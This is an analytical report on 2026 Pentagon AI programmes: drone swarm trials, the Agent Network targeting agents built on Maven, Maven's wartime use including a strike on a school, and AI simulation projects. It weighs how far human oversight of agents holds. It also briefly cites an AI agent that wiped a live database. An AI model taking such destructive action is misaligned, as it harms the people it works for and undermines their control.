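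The trial does offer useful evidence about coordination. Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* identifies the central problem as synchronisation and deconfliction, or getting several drones to the same place at the same moment without a collision. The drones in the video did this with live explosives, where a collision could have killed somebody. Arriving together helps in combat because a defender who can shoot down only one drone at a time has no chance to turn to the next. If one person can reliably control three attack drones, the same number of pilots can also attack three times as many targets. That is important because Western armies, Meier told Biggs, cannot train pilots on Ukraine's scale.

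The January swarm was smaller than others Auterion has run. Meier told Janes (2026) that the company's software had coordinated at least 20 drones at an Army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, and he told Biggs about a test of 22 with the Marine Corps. The live explosives were new in January, but they were a first only on American soil, since Israel reportedly used a drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021.

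A single staged attack is also very weak evidence of reliability. Three drones that each hit their target only half the time would still all hit in one test out of eight. The tanks were inflatable and stood in a column on a range, and neither account mentions jamming, nearby civilian vehicles or return fire. Auterion nevertheless wrote that the test had proved the system "in a contested, operationally realistic environment". To support that claim, it would have to repeat the attack many times with jamming, decoys among the targets and ordinary troops operating the system, and publish the misses as well as the hits.

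If the trial took place on 8 January, one day before Hegseth signed the memo, it also can't be a result of his order. In that case, he adopted a project that could already put drones in the air, which was a sensible choice.

The trial also fell short of the conditions that CDAO set in March. It used four drones, the minimum, of three types, but the official did not say whether different manufacturers had made them. One drone led the others. If an enemy had shot it down, the other three might have switched to a new leader and carried on, or they might have missed. CDAO asked for decentralised control because of this weakness.

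### Crucible 2

Companies submitted 133 proposals to the competition that followed the March call, and CDAO chose 25 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The office announced its selections on 2 June. The companies ranged from Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir to small start-ups, and included Auterion, the German company Helsing and the Ukrainian drone maker Skyeton.

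The event was scheduled for 22–26 June, again at Camp Blanding. CDAO organised it with Special Operations Command, the Army's special operations command, the Defense Innovation Unit and the drone association that had helped in January. (Jamison calls it the "Naval" Drone Association, but DefenseScoop's "National" appears to be correct.) The partners were well chosen because special operations units can try new equipment in small numbers and the Defense Innovation Unit already buys commercial drones. If special operations troops gave a demonstration themselves that week, Swarm Forge met the memo's six-month deadline with about two weeks to spare.

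The name "Crucible 2" implies an earlier Crucible 1. January's trial is the most likely candidate, although CDAO does not seem to have called it that at the time. The name could also be confused with the association's own "Drone Crucible", held at Camp Blanding on 4–6 December 2025. *Army Drone Team advances tactics at drone crucible competition* (Herlick, 2025) describes that event as a contest between military teams, with tasks such as flying through rooms. It tested pilots' skill, whereas CDAO wants software that needs fewer pilots.

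CDAO seems to have changed the terms for companies between March and June. In March, officials expected awards to depend on the field event. In June, according to Jamison, the office said that the selected companies would either demonstrate or observe, and that they "will be placed on contract" to continue the work. A company could therefore get a Swarm Forge contract without flying anything at the Crucible, so a contract does not prove that its drones worked. There may be good reasons to include observers, since a firm with a promising radio can learn a lot by watching other companies' swarms fail. CDAO has not published the value of the contracts or said which companies flew.

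Even less has been published about the results. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it demonstrated its swarm software at the June Crucible and successfully delivered "both offensive and defensive capabilities". This confirms that the event took place, but the company does not say how many drones it flew, whose drones they were, what they attacked or how often they succeeded. No other participant appears to have published as much.

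The same press release promotes Lockheed Martin's own product, but it gives much more detail about a separate Army exercise in which the company used a swarm to block hostile drones. According to the company, radar detected the attackers, a launcher on a truck released the defending drones, and these formed a three-dimensional wall that changed shape as the attackers moved or split up. The company says the wall still worked after two drones temporarily lost contact.

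CDAO could publish similar facts about Crucible 2 without revealing tactics, such as how many swarms completed their mission, how many did so under jamming, how many combined different companies' drones and how often an operator had to step in. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which kind of jamming split a swarm would use it. Simple totals would carry less risk and would help Congress tell whether the swarms performed well or the event was just a week of sales demonstrations.

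### Quarterly events and 90-day packages

CDAO promised a Crucible every quarter. If January's trial counts as the first, the second came five and a half months later. On a quarterly schedule a third was due in late September, but no public record of one had appeared by early December. CDAO may have held it without publicity, since it already had 25 companies under contract and would not need to advertise for new ones. The lack of a public record is therefore weaker evidence that no trial took place than it would have been in the spring. Still, two known events in eleven months are about half of what the office planned.

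The 90-day promise is harder to test because CDAO did not say when the count begins. The table tries three possible dates.

| Count starts | 90 days later | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January, when Hegseth signed the memo | 9 April | Companies could still submit white papers |
| 16 March, when CDAO issued its call | 14 June | CDAO had picked 25 companies, but Crucible 2 had not begun |
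| 26 June, the last scheduled day of Crucible 2 | 24 September | No public report named a unit with a swarm package |

Crucible 2 began 98 days after the call, so CDAO's 90-day promise makes sense only if the 90 days start later, such as on the day CDAO picks a winning swarm at a Crucible. CDAO also promised only that a package would be "ready for transition" within that time, and a unit may not receive it until months later.

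CDAO goes further on its website, though, saying that the project, launched with Special Operations Command, took new drone technology "from development to fielded use" by trained troops in only 90 days. It does not name the unit, the drone or the dates. The claim might refer to a small batch of equipment that special operations troops received outside the March competition, which would be a real achievement and one that the command might not want to discuss. Or it might describe the plan as if it had already happened. The next entry in the same timeline, on Agent Network, mixes achievements with plans, claiming "tangible results" and then describing what the project will do within its first year. And in May, Stanley told Congress that Swarm Forge was a "development program being tested", which would be an odd way to describe something troops were already using.

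Ninety days is also very short for the work involved. Stanley said that CDAO could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, by using agreements that avoid much of the normal purchasing process. Even then, a new contract would take up half the time. In the other half, the company would have to fix whatever went wrong at the Crucible, build enough drones and train the operators, while the department checked that the software was secure and the explosives safe to handle. Security approval alone normally takes 90 days or more. CDAO could save time by using existing contracts, accepting an earlier approval or asking the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver, but it would have to do most of these things at once.

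Scout AI, one of the 25 companies, develops AI agents to control military vehicles and drones. Before CDAO selected it, the company thought its technology needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy, according to TechSpot's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer*. Other companies may be further along, and Scout AI could supply one component of another company's package sooner. But the 90-day promise is realistic only for technology that was almost finished when it arrived at the Crucible. Swarm Forge would mainly choose and adapt such products. Anything more original would have to come back to several Crucibles, which makes the missing quarterly events more important.

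### Other drone programmes that look like Swarm Forge

The department runs several drone programmes at once, and it would be easy to credit Swarm Forge with what the others have done.

Drone Dominance is the largest purchase of small drones among these programs. It aims to buy more than 200,000 by 2027, mostly cheap ones that destroy themselves when they strike. The department chooses them through contests called Gauntlets, in which troops fly the companies' drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones and that the department planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second.

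The second Gauntlet also shows how much a defence contest can make public. Troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 kinds of drone from 19 companies. All 11 that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, an improvement on the first Gauntlet, when only 24 per cent managed 10 kilometres. The programme also named the leading companies in each category, which indicates who is likely to get the orders. Swarm Forge has published nothing comparable, though range is simpler to measure than teamwork and less sensitive. Auterion, whose software had coordinated January's swarm, did not make the leaderboard in the long-range part of this Gauntlet, which rewarded flying far and hitting a target rather than flying together.

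The "orchestrator" prize is much closer in purpose to Swarm Forge. On 13 January the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, in speech, text or touch, into instructions for many unmanned vehicles. Companies had to enter before the first round and complete each round to go on to a harder one (DIU, 2026). TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* gives the competition's length as six months.

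The prize is for the software layer between people and machines. A commander might say, "Watch this road until dawn and tell me if armoured vehicles appear," and the orchestrator would select which drones to send. Swarm Forge is mostly about how the drones then divide the road among themselves and cover for one that crashes. The two will overlap, because CDAO's call also covers command and control, and a swarm package needs some way for an operator to give orders.

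Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), one of the prize's sponsors, said the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That standard is more specific than "meaningful human command", and it would be hard to meet with the non-deterministic swarms CDAO wants, because an operator can see that a drone has turned left without knowing why.

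In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was developing software that would let one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems on land, at sea or in the air, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet. Its report does not establish a link between the software and the prize or Swarm Forge, though the description would fit either.

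DAWG has a far bigger budget than Swarm Forge. It took over most of Replicator, the Biden administration's effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific, and it also tests orchestration software with companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the department requested $54.6 billion for it in 2027, nearly all of it outside the base budget. Swarm Forge would share $500 million with the six other pace-setting projects.

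In May the department chose Shield AI, another of the Crucible 2 companies, to put its Hivemind software on a one-way attack drone called LUCAS so that groups of the drones can coordinate, according to the company's announcement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). It made this choice a month before Crucible 2, without waiting for Swarm Forge to compare the available software.

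| Effort | What it is for | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Small drones from several companies that fight together, with tactics for using them | January trial; Crucible 2 with 25 companies; no published scores |
| Drone Dominance | Buying cheap attack drones in bulk | Two Gauntlets; orders or plans for about 90,000 drones |
| Orchestrator prize | Software that turns a commander's instructions into tasks for many vehicles | Up to $100 million offered |
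| DAWG | Developing and acquiring autonomous systems on a large scale | $54.6 billion requested for 2027 |
| Hivemind on LUCAS | Swarm software for one particular attack drone | Shield AI selected in May |

These efforts could complement each other. Drone Dominance could supply the drones, Swarm Forge could make different models work together, and an orchestrator could let a commander direct them. Stanley told Congress that CDAO was testing Swarm Forge with both DAWG and the Drone Dominance team, so officials have seen the connection. Using the drones that won at the Gauntlets in a Crucible would be a good test of whether the efforts fit together. If Swarm Forge perfected its software on other models, a unit might receive thousands of Drone Dominance drones and swarm software that could not fly them.

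### What Autonomous Warfare Command may change

Hegseth wants to put the military's drone work under one headquarters. In a speech on 30 September 2026, he announced Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). He assigned the planning to a team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. West therefore knows both Drone Dominance, which that unit manages, and the Crucible, which it helped organise.

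The command is still mostly a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page version that West and his deputy issued on 30 November, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want the command to reach an initial working state by 1 October 2027, under a four-star officer whose name they plan to send to Trump by 7 January. They also set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on careers in robotics and the end of the year for consulting Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment.

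Permanent careers in robotics could help Swarm Forge as much as another Crucible. A swarm package needs people who know how to use it, and a soldier who learns in one posting may do unrelated work in the next. With a permanent robotics specialism, the services could keep those skills and pass them on. A single command could also write the doctrine that CDAO says is missing and decide which of the overlapping control programs the whole military should use.

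The command might also take over Swarm Forge. Its approved mission is to bring together the military and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly, which is close to the purpose of a Crucible. Vincent's account of the plan mentions neither Swarm Forge nor CDAO, so the project could move to the new command, stay where it is and supply the command with packages, or lose its companies to a bigger competitor. A move would give the swarms an obvious user with its own budget. It would also blur the responsibility Hegseth wanted for each project, because a leader who expects to hand over the work in 2027 has less reason to answer for a late package in 2026.

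There is already some movement towards larger, shared competitions. In September the Pentagon chose the same National Drone Association to run its "Top Drone" contests. *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* (Lawrence, 2026) describes them as a way to test equipment, spread tactics and find talented operators. The association is now involved in both kinds of event, so it could pass on what pilots learn in one to the engineers in the other.

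Congress may slow this down, because the department needs a law to create a full combatant command. West and his deputy wrote that without such a law, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has. That would let them start coordinating the drone programmes, but the next defence secretary could more easily dismantle a headquarters built on delegated powers.

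## Agent Network: evidence from official announcements and the wartime use of Maven

On 25 June 2026, in the same week as Crucible 2, the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, but it showed no software and named no unit that was using any. The only other evidence available to outsiders is what one of the project's two contractors says about its own product, and the record of the Maven Smart System, the older command software underneath it. Maven's record provides far more evidence than the contractor's statements because US forces relied on Maven in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February.

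### What the department announced

Hegseth gave the project a very wide scope in his memo, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." That range includes a staff working out over several weeks how to supply a fleet in the Pacific, and a targeting team with ten minutes to catch a missile launcher before it drives away. The planners need software that can compare long documents and calculate fuel, while the targeting team needs software that can spot one new report among thousands.

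By June the department was concentrating on the second kind of work. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise to shorten the time it takes to turn intelligence into options for commanders, but do not mention campaign planning. Perez, who covered the launch for the trade site MeriTalk, reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Predictive targeting could mean forecasting where a mobile launcher will be in an hour, based on its past movements and the roads it can use, or forecasting which targets a commander will want next. A wrong forecast of the launcher's location might send an aircraft to an unrelated lorry, while a wrong forecast of the commander's choices would mostly waste analysts' time.

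According to Perez, officials also want units to get their agents from one common network instead of each building their own. For example, European Command could take an agent that Southern Command uses to follow smuggling boats and adapt it to follow cargo ships.

CDAO leads the project, with Southern Command, European Command and Pacific Command as partners. Pacific Command is evidently the headquarters that Stanley called Indo-Pacific Command when he named it as co-lead in May. The three commands make a good test because their regions have little in common, so trying an agent with all of them would soon show whether it works only on one region's data. The department does not say why Central Command is not a partner, although it ran the war with Iran and so had the most recent experience of AI-supported targeting.

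The announcement also leaves unclear how much of the network existed in June. Officials describe the agents in the present tense but the benefits in the future, and they promise testing "throughout development and fielding". In the same text, Stanley calls the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", which is better read as an aim. The word "launched" does little to clarify this, because Stanley had told Congress six weeks earlier that CDAO had launched all seven projects, and according to his office's website, the office launched this one with Indo-Pacific Command alone.

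### From a sensor report to a decision

The department says agents will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders options "within seconds". It has not published the steps between the scanning and the options. The table shows what they might be in an invented case, a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher.

| Step | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
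| Sensor report | A satellite image shows a long vehicle under some trees | The satellite and existing recognition software |
| Connection | The image matches a radio signal from the same valley an hour earlier | Agents, since this is the scanning that the department describes |
| Identification | The vehicle is probably a launcher and not a timber lorry | Not stated; agents may propose an answer |
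| Checks | What stands nearby, whether the site is protected, how old the information is | Not stated |
| Options | Attack with an aircraft, follow with a drone, or wait | Agents |
| Decision | One option, or none | The commander |
| Strike and assessment | An aircraft attacks and a drone photographs the result | Troops and weapons, outside the role the department describes |

The department's firmest promise concerns the decision. Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every choice.

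That can be true and still leave the software with a great deal of influence. Suppose the agents find 200 suspicious vehicles overnight and show the commander the five they rate highest. He can refuse all five, but the software has selected them, in the everyday sense of the word, and nobody will look at the other 195. Mistakes among the 195 are harder to catch because the commander has no way of noticing a good option he was never shown.

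The wording of an option matters too. An agent could report "launcher, 85 per cent" and offer a choice of three weapons. From the same data, it could report "vehicle of unknown type, last photographed on Tuesday" and suggest sending a drone for another look. Most people would probably decide differently in the two cases.

The promised reduction to seconds applies only to the steps before the decision. If a staff used to spend six hours gathering information and the commander then spent ten minutes thinking, agents could remove nearly all of the delay without shortening those ten minutes. This becomes a problem when options arrive faster than people can consider them. One new option every 30 seconds makes 120 an hour, and a commander who gives each one five minutes can consider only 12. The command could find nine more people with the authority to decide, or ignore most of the options. Or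 the commander could spend 30 seconds on each, in which case human control would be mostly nominal.

### Palantir and Lumbra

The department named two companies, Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir supplies the base, which is its command-and-control work for the Maven Smart System. Maven is a sensible starting point because it already combines many sources of data on one screen and has users in the commands. Lumbra supplies the orchestration software, which assigns tasks to agents, passes results between them and limits what each may read. In the truck example, one agent might monitor satellite images, another radio signals, and a third write the options once the first two agents' findings matched.

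Lumbra is very small and young for a company with such a role. Its chief executive, Aaron Brown, is a former Army Ranger and CIA officer who helped plan the raid against Osama bin Laden, according to the Belfer Center's *Applying Agentic AI*, a notice for a Harvard seminar. He founded the company in 2025 with Michael Hiebert, a former special forces officer. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that an unnamed US intelligence agency gave the company a multimillion-dollar contract two months after it launched its platform, and that its agents were running on a top-secret defence network within six months. Lumbra raised the $25 million from investors led by Point72 Ventures and Ansa Capital. It had 17 staff, according to a recruitment page from around the time of the June launch.

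The platform, LumbraOS, has three parts. Nebula manages the agents and traces each claim they make back to the original data, so an expert can check it before anyone acts on it. StarChart links facts from different datasets and tags each fact by sensitivity, because a satellite image and an informant's report about the same truck may have different classifications. Astrolabe enforces rules about what agents may do, tests them before use and watches for alarming behaviour afterwards. Customers can also mix AI models from different companies, so a command could replace a weak model without replacing the rest.

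For targeting, the most valuable of these features is the ability to trace a claim to its source. An analyst who reads that there is a launcher in the valley can open the image and see whether it looks like one. But tracing shows only where a claim came from, and the source may be out of date, such as an image taken two years ago. At 20 seconds per claim, an option that rests on thirty claims would also take ten minutes to check, far longer than the agents took to produce it.

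Lumbra promises "human oversight on every agent action" in *Nebula*, its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace. If oversight means that a person approves each action, it is incompatible with agents that scan all day and answer in seconds. It could instead mean that a person can look up any action later, which is useful for an investigation but would not stop a bad strike.

### After the launch

CDAO published a rough plan for the project on its website. The office would first establish an agent framework (the shared permissions, logs and connections that every agent needs) and then deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". That year ends in January 2027 if counted from the memo, or in June 2027 if counted from the June launch, so the project would not be late if no targeting agent was in use by December 2026.

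The demonstration that Hegseth required from the project's users was due on 9 July, two weeks after the launch. A framework alone might have been enough for this, with a few Pacific Command officers showing that one agent could read one database. None of the three commands appears to have said publicly that it gave a demonstration, and the value of the two companies' contracts for the project does not seem to be public either. In November, Wheatley was still citing Lumbra's selection but did not describe anything the network had done since.

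The best sign of actual work is Lumbra's job advertisement *Technical Program Manager*, for someone to install the company's software at classified sites "in Florida, Europe, and Hawaii". Southern Command has its headquarters in Florida, European Command in Germany and Pacific Command in Hawaii. The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not prove that the job is for Agent Network. The advertisement does not name the project, and Florida is also home to Central Command and Special Operations Command.

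Lumbra also says in the advertisement that it has already won the contracts and that "the hard part is what comes next". Its engineers have to install the software in secure rooms, on networks with no link to the internet. They cannot download a missing file there, so forgetting one means a wasted trip across the world. The work is slow and must be done in person, and in mid-2026 Lumbra was still hiring someone to run it.

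Two of the partner commands had already started similar work, which will make Agent Network's results harder to identify. Stanley told Congress in May that CDAO was giving Indo-Pacific Command money and engineers for its Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which uses AI to help with supply decisions and their risks. European Command had worked with CDAO to turn Maven into a new command system, the Decision Advantage Environment, as a replacement for its older shared map of operations. As a next step, they were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for decision-making. This initiative sounds so much like Agent Network that the two may since have merged. If so, a success in Germany could be the result of years of earlier work.

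Agent Network also depends on Maven's programme director, whose name the Pentagon would not confirm in November. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post. Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, told her that the question of who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". It matters in practice for Agent Network because, if wrong position data from Maven leads an agent to propose a bad target, somebody has to determine whether Palantir, Lumbra or the government must fix it, and how many other options used the same data.

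### Maven in the war with Iran

The department called its part in the war Operation Epic Fury. In his May testimony, Stanley said that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. Maven had more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the president, and hundreds could work in it at once. The number of users had quadrupled, and its AI was using eight times as much data each day. Its engineers had also added new sources of intercepted signals and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

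The 13,000 targets average about 173 a day over the 75 days between the start of the war and the testimony. The early pace was much higher. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. No staff could prepare strikes at that rate by copying findings into slides, so the software very likely made a real difference. But Stanley does not say how many of the targets US forces would have struck without it. Some must have been fixed sites, such as air bases, that planners had known about for years.

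Stanley gives two very different figures for speed. He says in one place that Maven and the data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. Both can be right if they describe different jobs. A computer can find every report about one building in seconds. Synchronising means agreeing which aircraft attacks which target, in what order and with whose fuel, and that still took people hours. Stanley does not say when either measurement starts or stops.

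The wartime results are not evidence about Agent Network. The department announced the project's launch six weeks after the testimony, and Stanley credits none of the results to AI agents. Maven and Agent Network are easy to confuse because officials promise "seconds" for both and both include Palantir's software. The war does show that Maven, the base for Agent Network, works under heavy load. Hundreds of people can use Maven at once and its engineers can connect new data to it quickly, and agents would need both capabilities.

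The figures also don't measure accuracy. Stanley told Congress that the question "is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million people. To know whether it works, Congress would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified, how many strikes hit civilians and how many targets analysts removed after a check. Even if 99 per cent of the identifications were right, 130 would have been wrong.

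### The school in Minab

One American strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

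Both sides could be right. If a database held an old description of the site and Maven displayed it faithfully, the software worked as Palantir intended, and people still trusted the result too much. Each side also has an interest in its own account. Palantir has billions of dollars in military business to protect, and officials can more comfortably blame software than a named officer. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot say how much AI contributed, if at all.

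The reported causes are still a useful test for Agent Network, because producing options faster would not fix any of them. An agent that reads an old record quickly is still relying on old information. Arranging a strike in an afternoon instead of weeks may even make things worse, because it removes accidental checks. Over several weeks, someone might order a new photograph, or an analyst who knew the town might return from leave and object.

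Agents could also make deliberate checks that a human staff preparing 1,000 strikes a day cannot. They could compare each site with the latest image, a current street map and a list of schools, then repeat the comparison an hour before the attack. CDAO could require every option to show the age of its oldest important source, and could block a strike option if nobody had looked at the site recently. In its June announcement, the department says it will give priority to reducing "collateral risk", its term for the danger to civilians and their property, but it mentions no such feature.

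Warnings, such as a single analyst's doubt that a building is still in military use, also have to reach the commander along with the target. A summary that offers three options can easily leave them out.

Over-reliance is the hardest of the three to fix with software, since people tend to accept a computer's suggestion when they are tired or in a hurry. But CDAO could measure it fairly easily by mixing options it knows to be wrong with real ones during an exercise and counting how many of the wrong ones the staff reject. If the staff approve most of them, the commander's decision is not much of a safeguard.

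The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but it may have fewer people to do this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

### Sikka's limit

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, doubts that AI agents can do such demanding work reliably. He argued in July 2025 that agents will get tasks too computationally complex for current language models to handle, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

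His argument starts from how language models work. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, a model runs the same fixed series of calculations, whether the question is easy or hard, and it cannot add more within that pass. With the usual design, the transformer, reading a prompt of N tokens takes very roughly N² × d operations, where d depends on the size of the model.

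Sikka then applies the time-hierarchy theorem, a basic result in computer science which shows that a computer with more time can solve some problems that no program can solve in less. Specifically, if f(n) × log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), some problems can be solved in g(n) steps but not in f(n). So if a task needs about N³ operations and a model can perform only N² × d, the model cannot do the calculation once N is much larger than d. It will still give an answer, because it always produces a next token. Sikka concludes that people should take "extreme care" before using language models where accuracy matters.

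The mathematics is sound, but the limit applies to a single pass, and an agent makes many. If it writes out its working over 1,000 tokens, it can do about 1,000 times as much calculation as in a single pass and use each intermediate result in the next step. Defense One's summary is consistent with this, since it describes the failure as a task that is too complex for the number of tokens the model uses.

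An agent can also pass the calculation to another program. If a planner wants the shortest route for a supply aircraft that has to visit 15 bases, there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and no language model can compare them all in one pass. Ordinary route-planning software can find the best one without trying each in turn, so the model only has to write the request correctly and read the answer. Sikka's argument therefore applies well to a chatbot that must answer at once, but it does not show that an agent with time and good tools will fail.

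The department, however, wants to save time. A model that generates 100 tokens a second can generate only 1,000 for an answer due in ten seconds. Fast tools and running several agents in parallel help, but a hard question may still need more time than an easy one. It would be safer to let the agents take three minutes over some options than to limit every option to the same few seconds.

Errors also accumulate when a task takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and needs 20 steps, it gets the whole task right only about 82 per cent of the time, unless something catches the errors on the way. That is a good reason to have Lumbra's software check claims between steps as well as at the end. More calculation does not help with the kind of failure reported at Minab, because an agent can reason flawlessly from the newest record and still be wrong if that record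 is out of date.

Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs and editor of The Agent Times, told Defense One that sceptics underestimate what agents can already do. He said he has watched them finish weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He is equally firm about the danger, and cites a company whose agent wiped a live database. He worries about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Lumbra says its platform provides the leash and the logbook, but whether a human owns the call depends on the commands.

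### Keeping count of the agents

Many parts of the department are starting to use agents. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that keeping track of how each agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

Staff used an office tool to build more than 100,000 agents in five weeks, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. Reviewing each agent for ten minutes a year would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight people working full time, and ten minutes is far too little for an agent that helps to choose targets. Robert Malpass, then CDAO's deputy for intelligence, said in April that a test team was "working tirelessly" on how to judge the safety and reliability of work that includes AI. So CDAO was still developing its methods two months before it announced agents for targeting.

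Agent Network should be easier to govern than the office agents, since CDAO and two companies control what goes on it. A common network can have a single list of agents, each with an owner, and CDAO can switch off a faulty agent everywhere at once. But sharing agents also spreads faults faster. A mistake in a shared agent for recognising launchers would affect the Pacific, Europe and Latin America on the same day, whereas it would stay in one region if each command built its own agent.

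Agents that read one another's work can also mistake a single guess for independent confirmation. Suppose one agent guesses from a blurred image that a warehouse holds missiles, and writes this in a database. A second agent finds the entry and includes it in a report. A third sees the entry and the report, counts them as two sources that agree, and raises its confidence. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It long predates AI, but agents could do it in less than a minute. Tracing each claim to its original source would expose the problem, provided the software counts the image only once and someone has time to examine it.

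## Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant: evidence from official descriptions

Very little is public about these three projects. By early December 2026, officials had not publicly shown a working product from any of them or named a unit using one. In September, CDAO's website still described all three in the words of the January memo.

More is publicly known about some of these projects than others. Ender's Foundry has a research programme with a published purpose and length, and Open Arsenal has a four-day software event, but little is public about Project Grant beyond a co-leader. When CDAO took its new name in November, Stanley said that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Soldier Systems (2026). That is a fair description of GenAI.mil, but the public has not yet seen a prototype from any of these three projects.

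### Ender's Foundry and its two loops

According to the Department of War memo, Ender's Foundry will speed up "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" to keep the United States ahead of adversaries that use AI. Hegseth does not define the loops. Sim-dev probably means that engineers use a simulation to build and train a system, and sim-ops probably means that they use results from real operations and exercises to correct the simulation.

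Suppose the Army wants to protect a fuel depot with small interceptor drones that ram attacking ones. In sim-dev, engineers build a simulated depot, run thousands of attacks on it and train software to choose the best moment to launch. In the simulation, an interceptor takes 10 seconds to launch and another 30 to reach its target, and the attackers fly at 40 metres a second. The software learns to wait until the attackers are 2 km away, which saves battery power and leaves 10 seconds to spare.

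Soldiers then try the system in a live exercise on a cold morning. The batteries are slow to warm up, so launching takes 25 seconds and the interceptors arrive five seconds too late. Engineers put the real launch times into the simulation (the sim-ops step) and train the software again. It now launches the interceptors when the attackers are 3 km away, and at the next exercise they arrive in time. That exercise will probably expose another mistake, such as smoke that hides the attackers from the interceptors' cameras, and the engineers will repeat the process.

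The length of the whole cycle matters more than the computer's speed. If the simulator can run a million attacks overnight but the exercise data takes six months to reach the engineers, the software will train with the wrong launch time for those six months.

Simulations are also slow to set up. Experts from the Applied Physics Laboratory told Breaking Defense (2025) that traditional wargames, in which officers sit round a table with dice and maps, need so much labour that the military cannot hold them often. The same is true of high-end computer simulations such as AFSIM, which the military uses widely. The computer can play against itself, but people must first set up the forces, terrain and rules. AI could help most with this preparation, although officials have not said that Ender's Foundry will use it that way.

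In May, Stanley gave Congress the fullest official description of the project. He called it an "advanced simulation environment" for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics, and said it would draw on data from live exercises. His partner is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Mapes told Federal News Network that the project would also speed up testing. That is sensible if the engineers keep training and testing separate. If they train and test the depot's software in the same simulator, it will pass with the 10-second launch time but fail in cold weather.

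Ender's Foundry takes its name from Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy who thinks he is practising on a simulator learns that he has been commanding real ships against real targets (RealClearPolicy, *AI in an Age of Humanity*, 2026). The name is an odd choice for a project that will connect simulations to live operations, because the boy did not know that his orders would kill anyone.

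### DARPA's tactics engine

On 15 May, the day after Stanley's testimony, DARPA asked for proposals for a programme that it says "implements Ender's Foundry". DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a "tactics engine", software that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation to suggest tactics and adjust them as the situation changes.

DARPA wants the engine to offer commanders several very different strategies instead of one best answer. At the fuel depot, it might suggest launching interceptors early, hiding the tanks behind smoke or setting up decoy tanks a kilometre away. An enemy with similar software could work out the single best plan and prepare for it, but would find it harder to guess which of three good plans a commander will pick. Variety can also protect against errors in the simulation. If it is wrong about batteries, for example, the smoke may still work. That protection disappears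 if the strategies share a hidden assumption, such as a working radio link.

The programme has three parts, according to G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*: an "Asymmetric Advantage Engine", human-machine teaming, and experiments in live adaptation. Govly, a site that summarises government contracts, says the tests will take place on "live, virtual and constructive" proving grounds. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulators, and constructive tests simulate the people too. Government teams from IDA and MITRE, two non-profit research organisations, will help with the evaluation, so the companies will not be assessing their own work.

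DARPA also wants results that people can understand and check, which will be hard for the most original tactics. An officer can quickly follow the reason for launching interceptors earlier. But if the engine suggests leaving one side of the depot undefended because this drew attackers into a trap in 4,000 simulated attacks, the officer needs to know whether real attackers would behave the same way.

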